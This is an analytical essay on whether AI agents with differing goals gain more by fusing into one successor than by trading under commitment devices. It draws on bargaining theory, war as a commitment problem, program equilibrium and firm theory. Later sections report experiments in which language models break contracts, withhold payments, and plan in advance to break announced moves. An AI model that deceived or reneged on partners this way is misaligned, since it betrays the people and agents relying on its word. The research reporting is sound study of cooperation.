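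Even patient agents cannot sustain every division through repeated trade. An agent will keep accepting a fixed ration of *c* units per period only if √*c* is at least 2 − β, so with β = 0.9 it needs at least 1.21 units. Being alone is worth as much to it as eating 1 unit every period. Suppose bargaining gave it 1.1 units and its partner 2.9. Both would be better off than alone, but the weaker agent would leave the first time it won the toss. A fused agent could carry out that division indefinitely. Fusing can therefore help patient partners whose bargain is very unequal, even if they could sustain an equal one without it.

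The model also assumes that each side can see what the other received. If the lucky agent could hide its food, sharing would be much harder to sustain. The evidence is better for a simpler version in which only one side is free to leave. Thomas and Worrall report considerable empirical support for it in a later survey of labor contracts.

### When both sides would rather forgive

Carrying out the threat to end trade forever would hurt the innocent agent as much as the cheat. After a betrayal, both would gain 0.414 a period by resuming trade. If the lucky agent expects its partner to forgive it at once, it has no reason to share, and trade collapses. The ability to renegotiate could therefore eliminate the entire gain from trade.

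The agents don't need to stop trading forever to deter cheating, though. Keeping the food brings an extra 0.586 once, and each period without trade costs 0.414. With β = 0.9, two periods without trade are enough to deter cheating, and with β = 0.7, three are enough. *Sharing Risk Efficiently under Suboptimal Punishments for Defection* (Saunders, 2007) studies risk-sharing under punishments milder than the worst possible one. However, both sides would prefer to skip even a short break in trade.

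A better punishment benefits the innocent side. Suppose that after A cheats, B keeps all its own food until A has handed over a full 4 units once, and then both return to equal sharing. B does better during this punishment than under equal sharing, so it has no reason to waive it. A will hand over the food if its discount factor is at least about 0.83, because keeping it again would only prolong the punishment. So the chance to renegotiate need not undermine equal sharing between quite patient agents. Agents with discount factors between 0.586 and 0.83 would need a subtler scheme or would have to share less.

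Changing the terms can also save an agreement. Take two agents with β = 0.6, who are just patient enough to share equally, and suppose one of them unexpectedly receives 9 units instead of 4. If it has to give away half, its utility this period falls from 3 to 2.12. That loss of 0.88 is more than the 0.62 that continued trade is worth to it, so it leaves. But if the two can revise the split on the spot and let it keep 5.7 units, it stays. The other agent then gets 3.3 units and keeps its insurance, whereas under a fixed split it would get nothing and lose its trading partner.

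Baker and colleagues stress that partners can adapt informal agreements as new information arrives, without having to describe every event in advance. Revising an agreement helps when it keeps a worthwhile relationship going after a surprise, but it does harm when one side can foresee that it will be let off. A fused agent doesn't need this flexibility for a windfall like this one, because it would give each side 4.5.

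### When one side is getting stronger

So far, the worst either agent could do was stop trading. States can also fight. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why they ever do, since war destroys things and there should always be some peaceful division that both sides prefer. One of his answers is that both sides may know what that division is but be unable to trust each other to keep to it.

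Suppose A and B divide a pie of 1 today and another pie of 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the war destroys 10% of each pie and the winner takes what is left. B would win with probability 0.7, so fighting is worth 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26 to B and 0.54 to A. But A is growing stronger, and tomorrow B's chance of winning will be only 0.2.

To keep the peace, A can give B at most all of today's pie. Tomorrow B could get only 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 by fighting. If A dictates the terms, as the rising state does in Fearon's model, it will offer exactly that much. B can therefore expect at most 1.18 from peace and 1.26 from war, so it attacks today. Both sides know beforehand that the war will waste 0.2.

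A would do better if it could bind itself to give B 0.3 tomorrow. B would then get 1.3 and stay peaceful, and A would keep 0.7 instead of the 0.54 it expects from war. But tomorrow A would renegotiate and offer only 0.18, which B would have to accept. A's freedom to renegotiate therefore leaves it 0.16 worse off. In the food example, renegotiation only weakened the punishment for cheating, but here it prevents A from making the binding promise that peace depends on. According to Fearon, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't fear being attacked.

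The result depends partly on who sets tomorrow's terms. Avoiding a war tomorrow would save 0.1, and B needs at least 0.08 of that to prefer peace. An even split would give B only 0.05, for a total of 1.23, so B would still attack. If B could claim the whole 0.1, its total would be 1.28 and it would keep the peace.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a test that doesn't depend on how the two sides bargain. War is certain if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting increases from today to tomorrow by more than the total saving from peace. In the example, A could secure 0.54 today and 0.72 tomorrow. The increase of 0.18 is just short of the 0.2 that peace would save, so whether war happens still depends on how they bargain. If B's chance of winning fell to 0.1, A could secure 0.81 tomorrow, an increase of 0.27, and no way of bargaining would prevent the war.

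Patience makes this problem worse. Suppose the pies keep coming forever, B's chance of winning drops from 0.7 to 0.2 after the first one, and a war would destroy 10% of all of them. After the shift, A can always secure 0.72 of each pie by fighting, so B can never count on more than 0.28. Today's pie is the only large payment A can make. B prefers war if

0.63 > (1 − β) + 0.28β,

which is true for any discount factor above about 0.51. The more B cares about the future, the less one generous payment can make up for a permanent decline. Agents at 0.586 are patient enough to share food equally with no enforcer, and patient enough to go to war here.

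A fused agent would avoid the war in the two-pie example, because there would be no stronger A tomorrow to demand a better deal. It could give B 1.36 pies and A 0.64, which is 0.1 more than each expects from fighting. Because both sides value pie in proportion to its size, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would not by itself produce this division, so they would have to build it into the successor's design. They could use the opening lottery that Critch allows, with a 0.68 chance that the successor serves B alone. Both could gain from fusing if agreeing on the successor, checking it and running it used up less than 0.2 pies.

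A may be able to prevent B's attack and keep more than it would by fusing. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit the sources of its own strength. If A held back its growth so that B's chance of winning fell only to 0.3, B would get 1 + 0.27 = 1.27 from peace and would not attack. A would keep 0.73, more than it would get from the fused agent. European powers sometimes did something like this when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make compensating gains. This approach works only if the two can measure and transfer strength. There may be other ways to bind A, which could also be alternatives to fusion.

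The risk of war also depends on how fast power shifts. If both sides are very patient and war would destroy 10% of everything, Powell's test is met when the chance of winning moves by more than about 11 percentage points in one period. If B's decline of 50 points is spread over ten periods, each step falls well below that and war need not follow. The same applies when the two sides are bargaining over something that itself brings power, such as a mountain pass. A side can make small concessions for a long time without a war, but it may be unable to make one that suddenly transforms the military balance. Fearon suggests that Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939 partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more.

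The theory explains part of some wars, but probably very few wars entirely. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this alone caused the war, but he thinks it made Germany more willing to run risks that had other causes.

### Striking first and standing guard

Strength can also shift suddenly if attacking first is an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't protect them, however long they expect to live as neighbors, because the one who is killed can't punish the other.

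If whichever side attacks first wins with probability 0.6 and a war destroys 10% of the pie, the attacker expects 0.54 of the original pie. Each side would need at least that much in peacetime to have no reason to attack, but the two shares would add up to 1.08, more than the whole pie. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, since a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that real states often face a case this extreme, noting that the European powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage of striking first more often narrows the range of workable deals and leaves less room for other mistakes.

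Even a lasting peace can be expensive if it depends on weapons. In another of Powell's models, each side pays for the forces that deter the other. Suppose the two together spend 12% of their resources on these forces in every period, while a war would destroy 10%. If both are very patient, at least one would rather fight to end this spending, even if attacking brings no advantage. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

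For patient agents of steady strength, this expense is a much better reason to fuse than shared luck. Trade gave the food-sharers the full benefit of sharing once their discount factor reached 0.586, but guards have to be paid every year however patient the agents are. A fused agent would save the whole 12%, apart from whatever it needed against outsiders. The two could save as much by disarming together, but then either could secretly rearm against a defenseless partner, which would put them back in the gunslingers' position.

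## Whether a commitment device can replace fusion

Several of these failures would disappear if each side had a commitment device, a way to bind its future conduct that the other side can verify. In the two-pie example, A could then promise B 0.3 of tomorrow's pie, and they would avoid the war without fusing.

One objection to Dai's case for fusion is that agents able to check a successor could probably check each other's promises too. The strength of this objection depends on which promises they can check. The ability to make binding promises also creates a problem.

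### Programs that read each other's code

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B each gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. A threat to stop trading can't help them, because they have no future trade to lose.

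Now suppose that A and B each submit a computer program to move for them, and that each program reads the other's source code before it moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the simplest cooperative example, both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

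The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program defects. A then gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both worse than 3, so A keeps the original program, and so does B. Neither takes a risk by promising to cooperate, because the promise applies only if the other side has made it too.

Programs can also carry out uneven deals. Suppose both programs read the same random number, and the agreed text lets A defect one time in four while B cooperates. A averages 3.25 and B averages 2.25, still much more than the 1 B would get by submitting a different program. Repeated trade can't support every deal of this kind. In the food example, the agent with a ration of 1.1 units would leave the first time it won the toss, unless it had bound itself beforehand to stay.

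Visible code doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither can gain by switching to a different program, so that is a program equilibrium too.

### When the programs differ

A program that cooperates only if the other program's text matches its own will defect over a trivial difference. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard and McAfee each published such a program in the 1980s, one in BASIC and the other as a mathematical formula. The two would defect against each other. AIs with different goals would almost never have identical code. Their designers could agree on a single program in advance, but that agreement is already a large part of what fusion requires.

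LaVictoire and colleagues proposed a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each is searching for a proof about a program that is itself searching for a proof. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

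If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot could use it to show that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. This implication is provable from the code, so by Löb's theorem the statement does have a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate. A defector can't exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system will never prove that the defector cooperates. The method also works for programs written in different programming languages.

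Real agents can't search for proofs forever, so Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. One such program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other if the limit is high enough, even though the rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. This follows from Löb's theorem, because a proof that both defect would make both defect. If the program can only consider proofs of up to 10 characters, it can't even prove that a program written to always defect will defect, so it cooperates and gets 0. Two agents could therefore read each other's code perfectly and still be wrong about how their promises will interact.

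Simulation also avoids the problem. A program by Oesterheld cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies that move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation usually starts another until one cooperates outright and the others copy it, which takes about 100 levels on average. A player who always defects against this program gets an average payoff of only 1.03, so cooperating is better.

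All of these programs are easy to read compared with a modern AI. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models 239 short programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategy names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. Newer models would presumably do better, but a trained neural network has no such readable text. *An Economy of AI Agents* stresses that even the developers of AI systems, who have all of the code, can't be sure what the systems are optimizing.

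*Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that an agent may also hide part of its code or change it after the inspection. Partial knowledge can still help. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues found that programs could sustain more cooperation the more they could learn about each other (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

### Is reading code the same as merging?

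In a 2009 online exchange, Dai suggested that two agents who know each other's source code can do the same things as two agents who agree to merge. Dai thought both probably relied on the same technology, too. To prove what code it runs, an AI would have to rebuild itself from scratch while the other AI watched. To merge, the two would build a new AI while both watched, then transfer their resources to it. Dai called both procedures "secure joint construction".

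When another participant asked for a model simple enough to program, Dai proposed a construction service that takes a program from each player and builds one machine for each distinct program. Players can then hand their resources to the machine, which makes their moves for them. In equilibrium, everyone submits the same program and hands over their resources. The program cooperates if everyone has done so and defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, a player who holds back gets at most 1 instead of 3. This setup is nearly the same as Tennenholtz's example, except that the players also give up their resources.

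There is a good argument that a commitment device and fusion can achieve the same outcomes. A fused agent's plan covers what to do with A's old assets and B's. If A and B can each bind themselves to carry out the part that concerns their own assets, they reach the same outcome without fusing. But the commitment has to be very broad. A and B must share whatever they learn, because the fused agent would use all of it. The commitment must also cover every future version of each agent and every asset, including any copy that one of them has hidden. Dai's model also assumes an honest construction service and players who have already settled on a program.

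Even if the outcomes are the same, fusion may take less work than transparency. If Dai was right in 2008 that a new mind is easier to check than an existing one, and agents can prove their code only by rebuilding themselves, transparency takes two supervised constructions and fusion takes one. Dai's claim assumes that watching a mind being built shows what it will want. This is plausible for software written line by line, but less so for a network that acquires its goals during training.

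However, contracts may not require either agent to open its mind to inspection. A and B could jointly build a simple program that holds the goods and releases them when both sides have performed. If a new mind with complicated goals is easy to check, a new program with a single duty should be even easier to check. Dai's 2008 claim therefore supports contracts at least as much as fusion.

A program like this can control only what the agents give it and act only on facts it can check. It could hold tomorrow's 0.3 of a pie for B only if it could stop a much stronger A from seizing that share. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, three AIs build Consensus-1 to enforce their division of space. Building an enforcer that powerful is a far bigger undertaking than setting up an escrow account.

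### Contracts between artificial agents

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) reports an early test of binding contracts between reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Before play, one agent could propose a contract that moved reward between agents depending on what they did. The others could accept or refuse, and nobody could back out after signing.

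In the prisoner's dilemma above, having each defector pay the other player 2 would be enough to make cooperating always the better choice. Cooperating would then bring 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator, and 2 rather than 1 against a defector.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, and everyone can observe the whole game, every equilibrium without empty threats maximizes the total reward. In simulated problems such as traffic and the management of a shared resource, their learners cooperated in groups of two, four and eight. Requiring everyone to observe the whole game is a strong condition, since it rules out the uncheckable investments that cause hold-up. The agent who proposes the contract can also take the entire gain, which in the prisoner's dilemma would leave the proposer with 5 and the other player with 1. If several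 agents can make proposals, some of the inefficiency can return.

Language models can write their own contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models played on a board of red and blue squares. One player had red chips and the other had blue chips, and moving onto a square required a chip of the same color. The players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but without a contract they broke 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. When the players could turn their agreement into code that made the payments automatically, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

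Contracts written in ordinary language, with another model as judge, did worse than coded ones. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both reached the goal in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with no contract and 46% with ordinary-language contracts. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few for the players to finish. But players with ordinary-language contracts were much less likely to arrange the extra trades they needed, often because they thought the contract already covered those trades. The models tested are well behind current ones, so the size of the effect may not hold for newer models. Still, binding the players to an agreement didn't help when the agreement was inadequate.

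A cleaner test concerns renegotiation, on which Hart and Moore disagreed with Maskin and Tirole. In Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, a seller can spend 8 to adapt a product to one buyer, which raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22. Adapting leaves the pair 4 better off, but once the seller has paid for it, the buyer can offer almost nothing. One remedy is to give the buyer an option to purchase at 15. The buyer will use it only if the product is worth more than 15, so the seller has a reason to adapt.

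Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played this game in both roles. When the buyer could only pay 15 or walk away, the seller adapted in all 288 games. When the buyer could let the option lapse and make its own offer, the seller adapted in none of 288 games. For agents like these, the ability to rule out renegotiation was therefore worth the full 4. In an earlier experiment with the same renegotiable option, human sellers adapted in 67% of pairs, compared with 42% without any contract. People seem to treat the contract price as fair even when it isn't binding, but the models did not. Removing the instruction to maximize profit did not change the models' investment.

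The device makes a deal possible, but the buyer and seller still have to find terms that suit them both. At an option price of 15, the buyer earns 7 from the adapted product, but it could earn nearly 10 by refusing any contract and buying the ordinary product for almost nothing. This conflict didn't show up in the experiment because a buyer who refused the offered contract got nothing. At an option price of 11, the buyer would earn 11 and the seller 3, so both would prefer the contract to having none.

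Without a commitment device, current models often break contracts. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested how Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out supply contracts over 11 simulated weeks with nobody to enforce them. With a partner that kept to the contract unless cheated, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol was the worst as a customer, and typically withheld the last payment once the goods had arrived. Making the contract easier to fulfill didn't help. Telling the models not to cheat, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced the rate to between 3% and 13%.

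An escrow program would stop the withheld payments, but it wouldn't improve the contracts' terms. The models left out clauses for spoiled ingredients or late deliveries unless told to include them, and about 15% of their contracts left one side worse off than no deal.

The other side also has to recognize a commitment as binding. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models formed a private plan, announced a move and then acted. In the games with the most deception, the models had already planned to break over 90% of the announcements they broke. Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, and this difference gave one kind of model an advantage throughout the game.

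### When both sides lock in too much

A perfect commitment device can cause bargaining to break down. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, a post from June 2026, describes two AIs that can make fully credible commitments and have no private information, so two of the usual explanations for conflict don't apply. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to a demand or to a program that chooses one. If one commits to demanding 50% of a resource and the other commits to demanding 70%, no division satisfies both, and each carries out whatever it planned to do if bargaining failed.

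Suppose a fight would leave each side with 0.2 of a pie on average. A can bind itself to demand either 0.5 or 0.7 before it knows what B has done. If B is still uncommitted, it will take what remains, since even 0.3 is better than fighting. If B has already locked in 0.5, a demand of 0.7 starts a fight. Let *p* be the probability that B has done so. A does better by demanding 0.7 if

0.7(1 − *p*) + 0.2*p* > 0.5, which means *p* < 0.4.

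If A correctly estimates a 30% chance of a clash, it demands 0.7, and 30% of the time the two destroy 0.6 of the pie, even though A has made no error in reasoning. Without the device, A could foresee the clash and settle for 0.5.

Conditional programs avoid some of these clashes. A's program might demand everything if it can prove that B's program would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. But that gives B a reason to choose a program that provably won't give in. A might also refuse to look at B's commitments, because B gains nothing from an early demand unless A sees it and yields. If both refuse to look, they may discover too late that their demands are incompatible.

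The same race can happen over the negotiators' character. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that a principal often does better by sending an agent that is less eager for a deal. People can choose an AI's preferences quite freely, so both sides may build stubborn negotiators and lose the deal.

Softer commitments reduce the damage from a clash. A reader of *A high-level model of AI bargaining* proposed one in which each side destroys part of the other's share in proportion to how far the demands overlap. If both demand 51%, each ends up with 47% and there is no war. But less damaging clashes encourage bolder demands. If a clash left each side with 0.3 instead of 0.2 in the example above, A would demand 0.7 whenever *p* was below 0.5.

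"Safe Pareto improvements" are meant to get around this. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes them as restrictions on commitments that are guaranteed not to harm anyone. For example, both sides could commit to choosing their demands as though a clash still meant a fight, but to doing something less destructive if they do clash. They would clash as often as before but lose less each time. This doesn't determine who gets the larger share, and both sides have to adopt the arrangement before either locks in a demand.

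Fusion has the same problem, because the two have to bargain over the successor's goals. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes the written specification of a jointly trained successor among the things AIs might fight over. Clip could insist on a successor that tosses a coin to decide whether to make 100 of each object or 140 paperclips and no staples. Clip would average 120 paperclips and Staple 50 staples, which is above Staple's fallback of 40. If Staple has committed to the same demand with the roles reversed, no successor will satisfy them both, and each gets 40 instead of 100 unless they can still trade.

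Fusion requires only one bargain, but this does not by itself reduce the expected loss, because that bargain covers everything. Suppose any negotiation has a 5% chance of ending in a clash. Negotiating a fusion puts ten years of gains at risk together, whereas ten yearly contracts put one year at risk each time. The average loss is 5% of the gains either way, and the agents who trade can learn from an early failure. Fusion has the advantage only if its single negotiation is less likely to fail than a typical yearly one.

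### What commitment leaves for fusion to do

A commitment device works best against hold-up. In the earlier investment example, A and B reached the full 80 once an enforcer could verify whether A had adapted. Fusion offers no further gain where Maskin and Tirole's scheme works. A device that also prevents renegotiation would remove one objection to that scheme, though not the one about small doubts.

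Shifting power is harder to handle because the device has to bind an agent that will later be stronger. If A can alter its own future conduct in a way that B can check, the device prevents the war in the two-pie example. If A's promise depends on an outside enforcer, that enforcer has to stay strong enough to enforce it as A grows.

Two armed agents also have to disarm in a safe order. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, each verifying the other's last step before taking its own. The sequence must never leave a player better off stopping than continuing, and some games have no such sequence.

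Even after the agents disarm, they may need to keep checking for hidden weapons. Suppose inspections cost 3% of their joint income every year, compared with the 12% they used to spend on guarding against each other. At an interest rate of 5%, inspecting forever costs as much as a single payment of 60% of one year's income. Fusing would be the better choice if it cost less than that in total and ended the need for inspections. If one check of each agent's code could bind it permanently, inspections would be unnecessary and fusing would lose this advantage.

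Binding promises do little to solve the problem of private information, but letting one agent inspect another may help a lot. In the earlier example, A's cost of doing a job was either 20 or 80, and B's best offer missed half of the worthwhile trades. If A could prove its cost, it would prove a cost of 80 whenever B offered slightly more than 80 for doing so. B could then infer from silence that the cost was 20, and they would never miss a worthwhile trade. This works only if A can show B the relevant fact, and A may not want to let B inspect its whole mind just to prove its cost.

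Two agents can't write a clause for an event that neither has imagined. They can at most commit to a rule for deciding what to do when one occurs. To handle any such event, the rule would have to rank outcomes that neither agent has thought of and give some weight to what each agent wants. If both agents followed this rule with all their assets, they would behave like a fused agent. They would have to agree on the same weights that fusion requires, and they would still have to keep two minds bound to the rule instead of one.

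## What shared values remove and which costs remain

Keeping two minds to one rule takes continual effort when each would rather do something else. A fused agent avoids this effort because it has only one goal. Company mergers are therefore a misleading guide to the drawbacks of fusion, because the staff keep their own interests. Some known limits on mergers come from those separate interests and would not apply to a fused agent. Others arise because people know different things, and these would remain even if everyone wanted the same thing.

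### How buying a firm weakens incentives

Buying a firm moves control from one set of people to another, so it strengthens one side's incentives and weakens the other's. Grossman and Hart use insurance as an example. An independent agent owns the list of clients and an employed agent doesn't, even if both earn the same commission. The independent agent can take the list to another insurer, so they have good reason to look for clients who will stay for years. If the insurer buys the list, it has more reason to spend money on keeping those clients, because the agent can't leave with them, but the agent has less reason to look for lasting clients.

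This brings back the puzzle of why a buyer that merges with its supplier can't leave the supplier's business as it was and step in only where that helps. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, traces the term for this, "selective intervention", to Oliver Williamson. Williamson (2009) argues in *The limits of firms* that even economies of scale would survive a merger, because the supplier could go on serving its other customers.

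Grossman and Hart answered that an owner can't credibly promise to hold back. Crémer (2010), in *Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle*, compares this with other answers and finds that in all of them the owner still has choices to make after signing the contract. In Michael Riordan's version, the owner controls the accounts. Suppose a division manager can save the firm 100 through work that costs the manager 30, and the owner promises the manager half the savings. Once the manager has done the work, the owner can charge extra overheads to the division, so that the savings look like 20, and pay only 10. A manager who expects this won't do the work, and the two together lose 70. If the division were a separate company, its manager would control the accounts and keep the profits, and so would do the work.

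Firms try to make up for the weaker incentives by supervising their managers more closely, which uses up the limited time of the people at the top.

### Why a fused agent can intervene selectively

Both problems arise only when people want different things. Riordan's owner cheats because paying the bonus leaves less for the owner, and the manager needs a bonus because only the manager bears the burden of the work. In a fused agent, the part that runs Clip's old factory and the part that plans for both factories rank outcomes the same way. The part that runs the factory would spend 30 to save 100 without a bonus, and the part that plans would gain nothing by hiding the result. For the same reason, A and B would reach the full 80 in the earlier investment example if they fused.

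Selective intervention should therefore work in a fused agent even though it fails in companies. The agent can have each site do what it did before and change only what it can improve. Apart from the costs of creating the agent and keeping it sound, it never has to do worse than the two traders did.

Fusion also makes it easier for agents to learn what each other knows, because the parts of a fused agent have no reason to mislead each other. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1975 that a company can learn what its supplier knows more easily if it owns the supplier. Grossman and Hart replied that they couldn't see what new way of communicating a merger would open up, since a customer can put an audit in its contract with an independent supplier, just as an owner can audit a subsidiary. That is a good reply for human staff, who may have reasons to mislead an owner just as they would a customer, but it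 doesn't apply to a fused agent. If the agent's parts are software, they may also be able to copy their data and memories to each other directly.

Conflicting interests are only one explanation for why firms stop growing. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, lists two others. Arrow's explanation concerns how information is structured inside a firm. Ludwig von Mises's, which Klein prefers, is that people need market prices to calculate which uses of resources are worthwhile, and a firm that absorbed its markets would lose those prices. Neither explanation assumes selfishness, so shared values alone don't remove these limits on growth.

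### Teams that agree on everything

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner define a team as a group whose members have exactly the same goal but observe different things. Because they share a goal, nobody lies or shirks. The team still has to decide who should observe what, who should tell whom, and what each member should do with the information it has, and all of this uses resources.

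A fused agent would be a team in this sense if it had parts in different places. It would start with everything the two original agents knew, but later facts would turn up at one site or the other.

Suppose the fused agent owns two factories, East and West, that share a power line. The line can carry only one large job a day, and if both factories start one, the line trips and neither job gets done. Each factory receives one order a day, worth 10 or 2 with equal probability, and only that factory knows the order's value.

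If the factories never communicate, the best they can do is let the same one use the line every day, which brings in 6 on average. If each instead started only when its order was worth 10, the average would be 5, because both would start on a quarter of days and neither would on another quarter.

Now let East send West a message each day. East uses the line if its order is worth 10, and otherwise West uses it. The average is

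½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8,

which is as much as they could get if both knew everything. The message is worth 2 a day. If it costs 0.5 to send, they keep 7.5. They can do slightly better if East sends a message only when it has a valuable order, and West takes silence as permission to start. East then pays for a message every other day, and they keep 7.75. But if one message in ten gets lost, the line trips on 5% of days and the average falls to 7.25.

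Two separate owners would have the same message costs and would also have to deal with false claims. If East's owner kept everything East earned, East would claim to have a valuable order every day, and the joint average would fall back to 6. A simple contract would be enough to fix this here, because if East had to pay West 6 each time it used the line, it would use it only for orders worth 10. Fusing would save the owners from negotiating and collecting the fee, but they would still have to pay for the messages.

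Processing the messages takes work too. If 1,024 factories shared the line, someone would have to find the most valuable order each day. A processor that makes one comparison a second would take 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the factories compared orders in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, they would have the answer after 10 rounds but would still need 1,023 comparisons. The fused agent can finish sooner by using more processors, but agreement about goals doesn't reduce the amount of calculation.

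### Dispersed knowledge and internal prices

Friedrich Hayek thought this kind of problem would defeat anyone who tried to run an economy from the center. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much useful knowledge consists of short-lived local facts, such as which machine is idle or which ship is half empty. No central office could collect all of these in time to use them. Prices remove the need to collect them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people who use tin cut back without knowing what caused the shortage.

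But prices don't require separate owners. Suppose the fused agent has 100 units of electricity a day to divide between East and West. The next unit is worth 100 − *e* at East when East has *e* units, and 60 − *w* at West when West has *w* units. The central planner doesn't know these values. It announces a price of 20 per unit and asks each factory how much it would use at that price. East asks for 80 and West for 40, which is 20 units too many. The planner raises the price to 30, and they ask for 70 and 30. This is the best possible division, since the last unit is worth 30 in both places. The planner found it from four numbers, without seeing how either factory works.

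With separate owners, these prices would be less accurate. If East had to pay for its electricity, it could understate the value of each unit by 10. The price would settle at 25, East would get 65 units, and its owner would gain 312.5, but the two owners together would lose 25. With thousands of buyers, no single buyer could move the price this much, so fusion improves on market prices mainly where there are few traders.

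Companies seldom run themselves this way. Crémer points out that they use internal prices to measure their divisions' performance but don't let the divisions trade freely at those prices. One likely reason is that managers would manipulate the prices, as East did. A fused agent wouldn't have that problem, but prices would still be a poor guide to large all-or-nothing decisions. To decide whether to build a second power line, the planner would need to know its total value to both factories, which it can't work out from the price of one more unit of electricity.

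Mises's objection also still applies in part. A company can check its internal calculations against the prices that other companies pay. A fused agent that owned everything could calculate a price for anything, but it would have no outside prices to help it catch mistakes.

Most of these costs don't count against fusion, because traders face them too. East and West need to exchange messages whether they have one owner or two. Dispersed knowledge would make fusion worse than trade only if the fused agent centrally made decisions that the sites could make better. It has no motive to do that, but its planner could still misjudge which decisions to leave to the sites.

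### One AI or a team

Experiments that compare one language-model agent with a team of agents on the same task give some idea of how large coordination costs can be. These experiments test coordination under a common assigned goal. None of them fuses agents with different values, so they can't show whether fusion would work. They are more relevant to how a fused agent should organize itself.

A fair comparison between a team and a single agent has to account for the extra computing the team uses. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) matched computing budgets across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gave one agent and a team the same total amount of reasoning text. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen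 Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) allowed both the same number of model calls while tuning their instructions. *AgentRadio* (2026) compared a team of four agents with the best of six attempts by a single agent, at nearly the same price.

| Study | Task | Success of one agent | Success of the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (best structure) |
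| Kim and colleagues | Repairing software | 52% | 44% to 51% |
| Kim and colleagues | Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% to 35% |
| Tran and Kiela | Questions that link four facts (DeepSeek-R1 70B) | 38% | 33% |
| Dylan and colleagues | Household tasks in a text game (a small model) | 75% | 77%, within the margin of chance |
| *AgentRadio* | Long tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | 38% | 62% |

These differences mostly depend on whether the task splits into separate parts. In the financial task, one agent could read the news about regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps: look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft it. The teams assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Across all six sets of tasks, the teams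 did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, with results ranging from 81% better to 70% worse.

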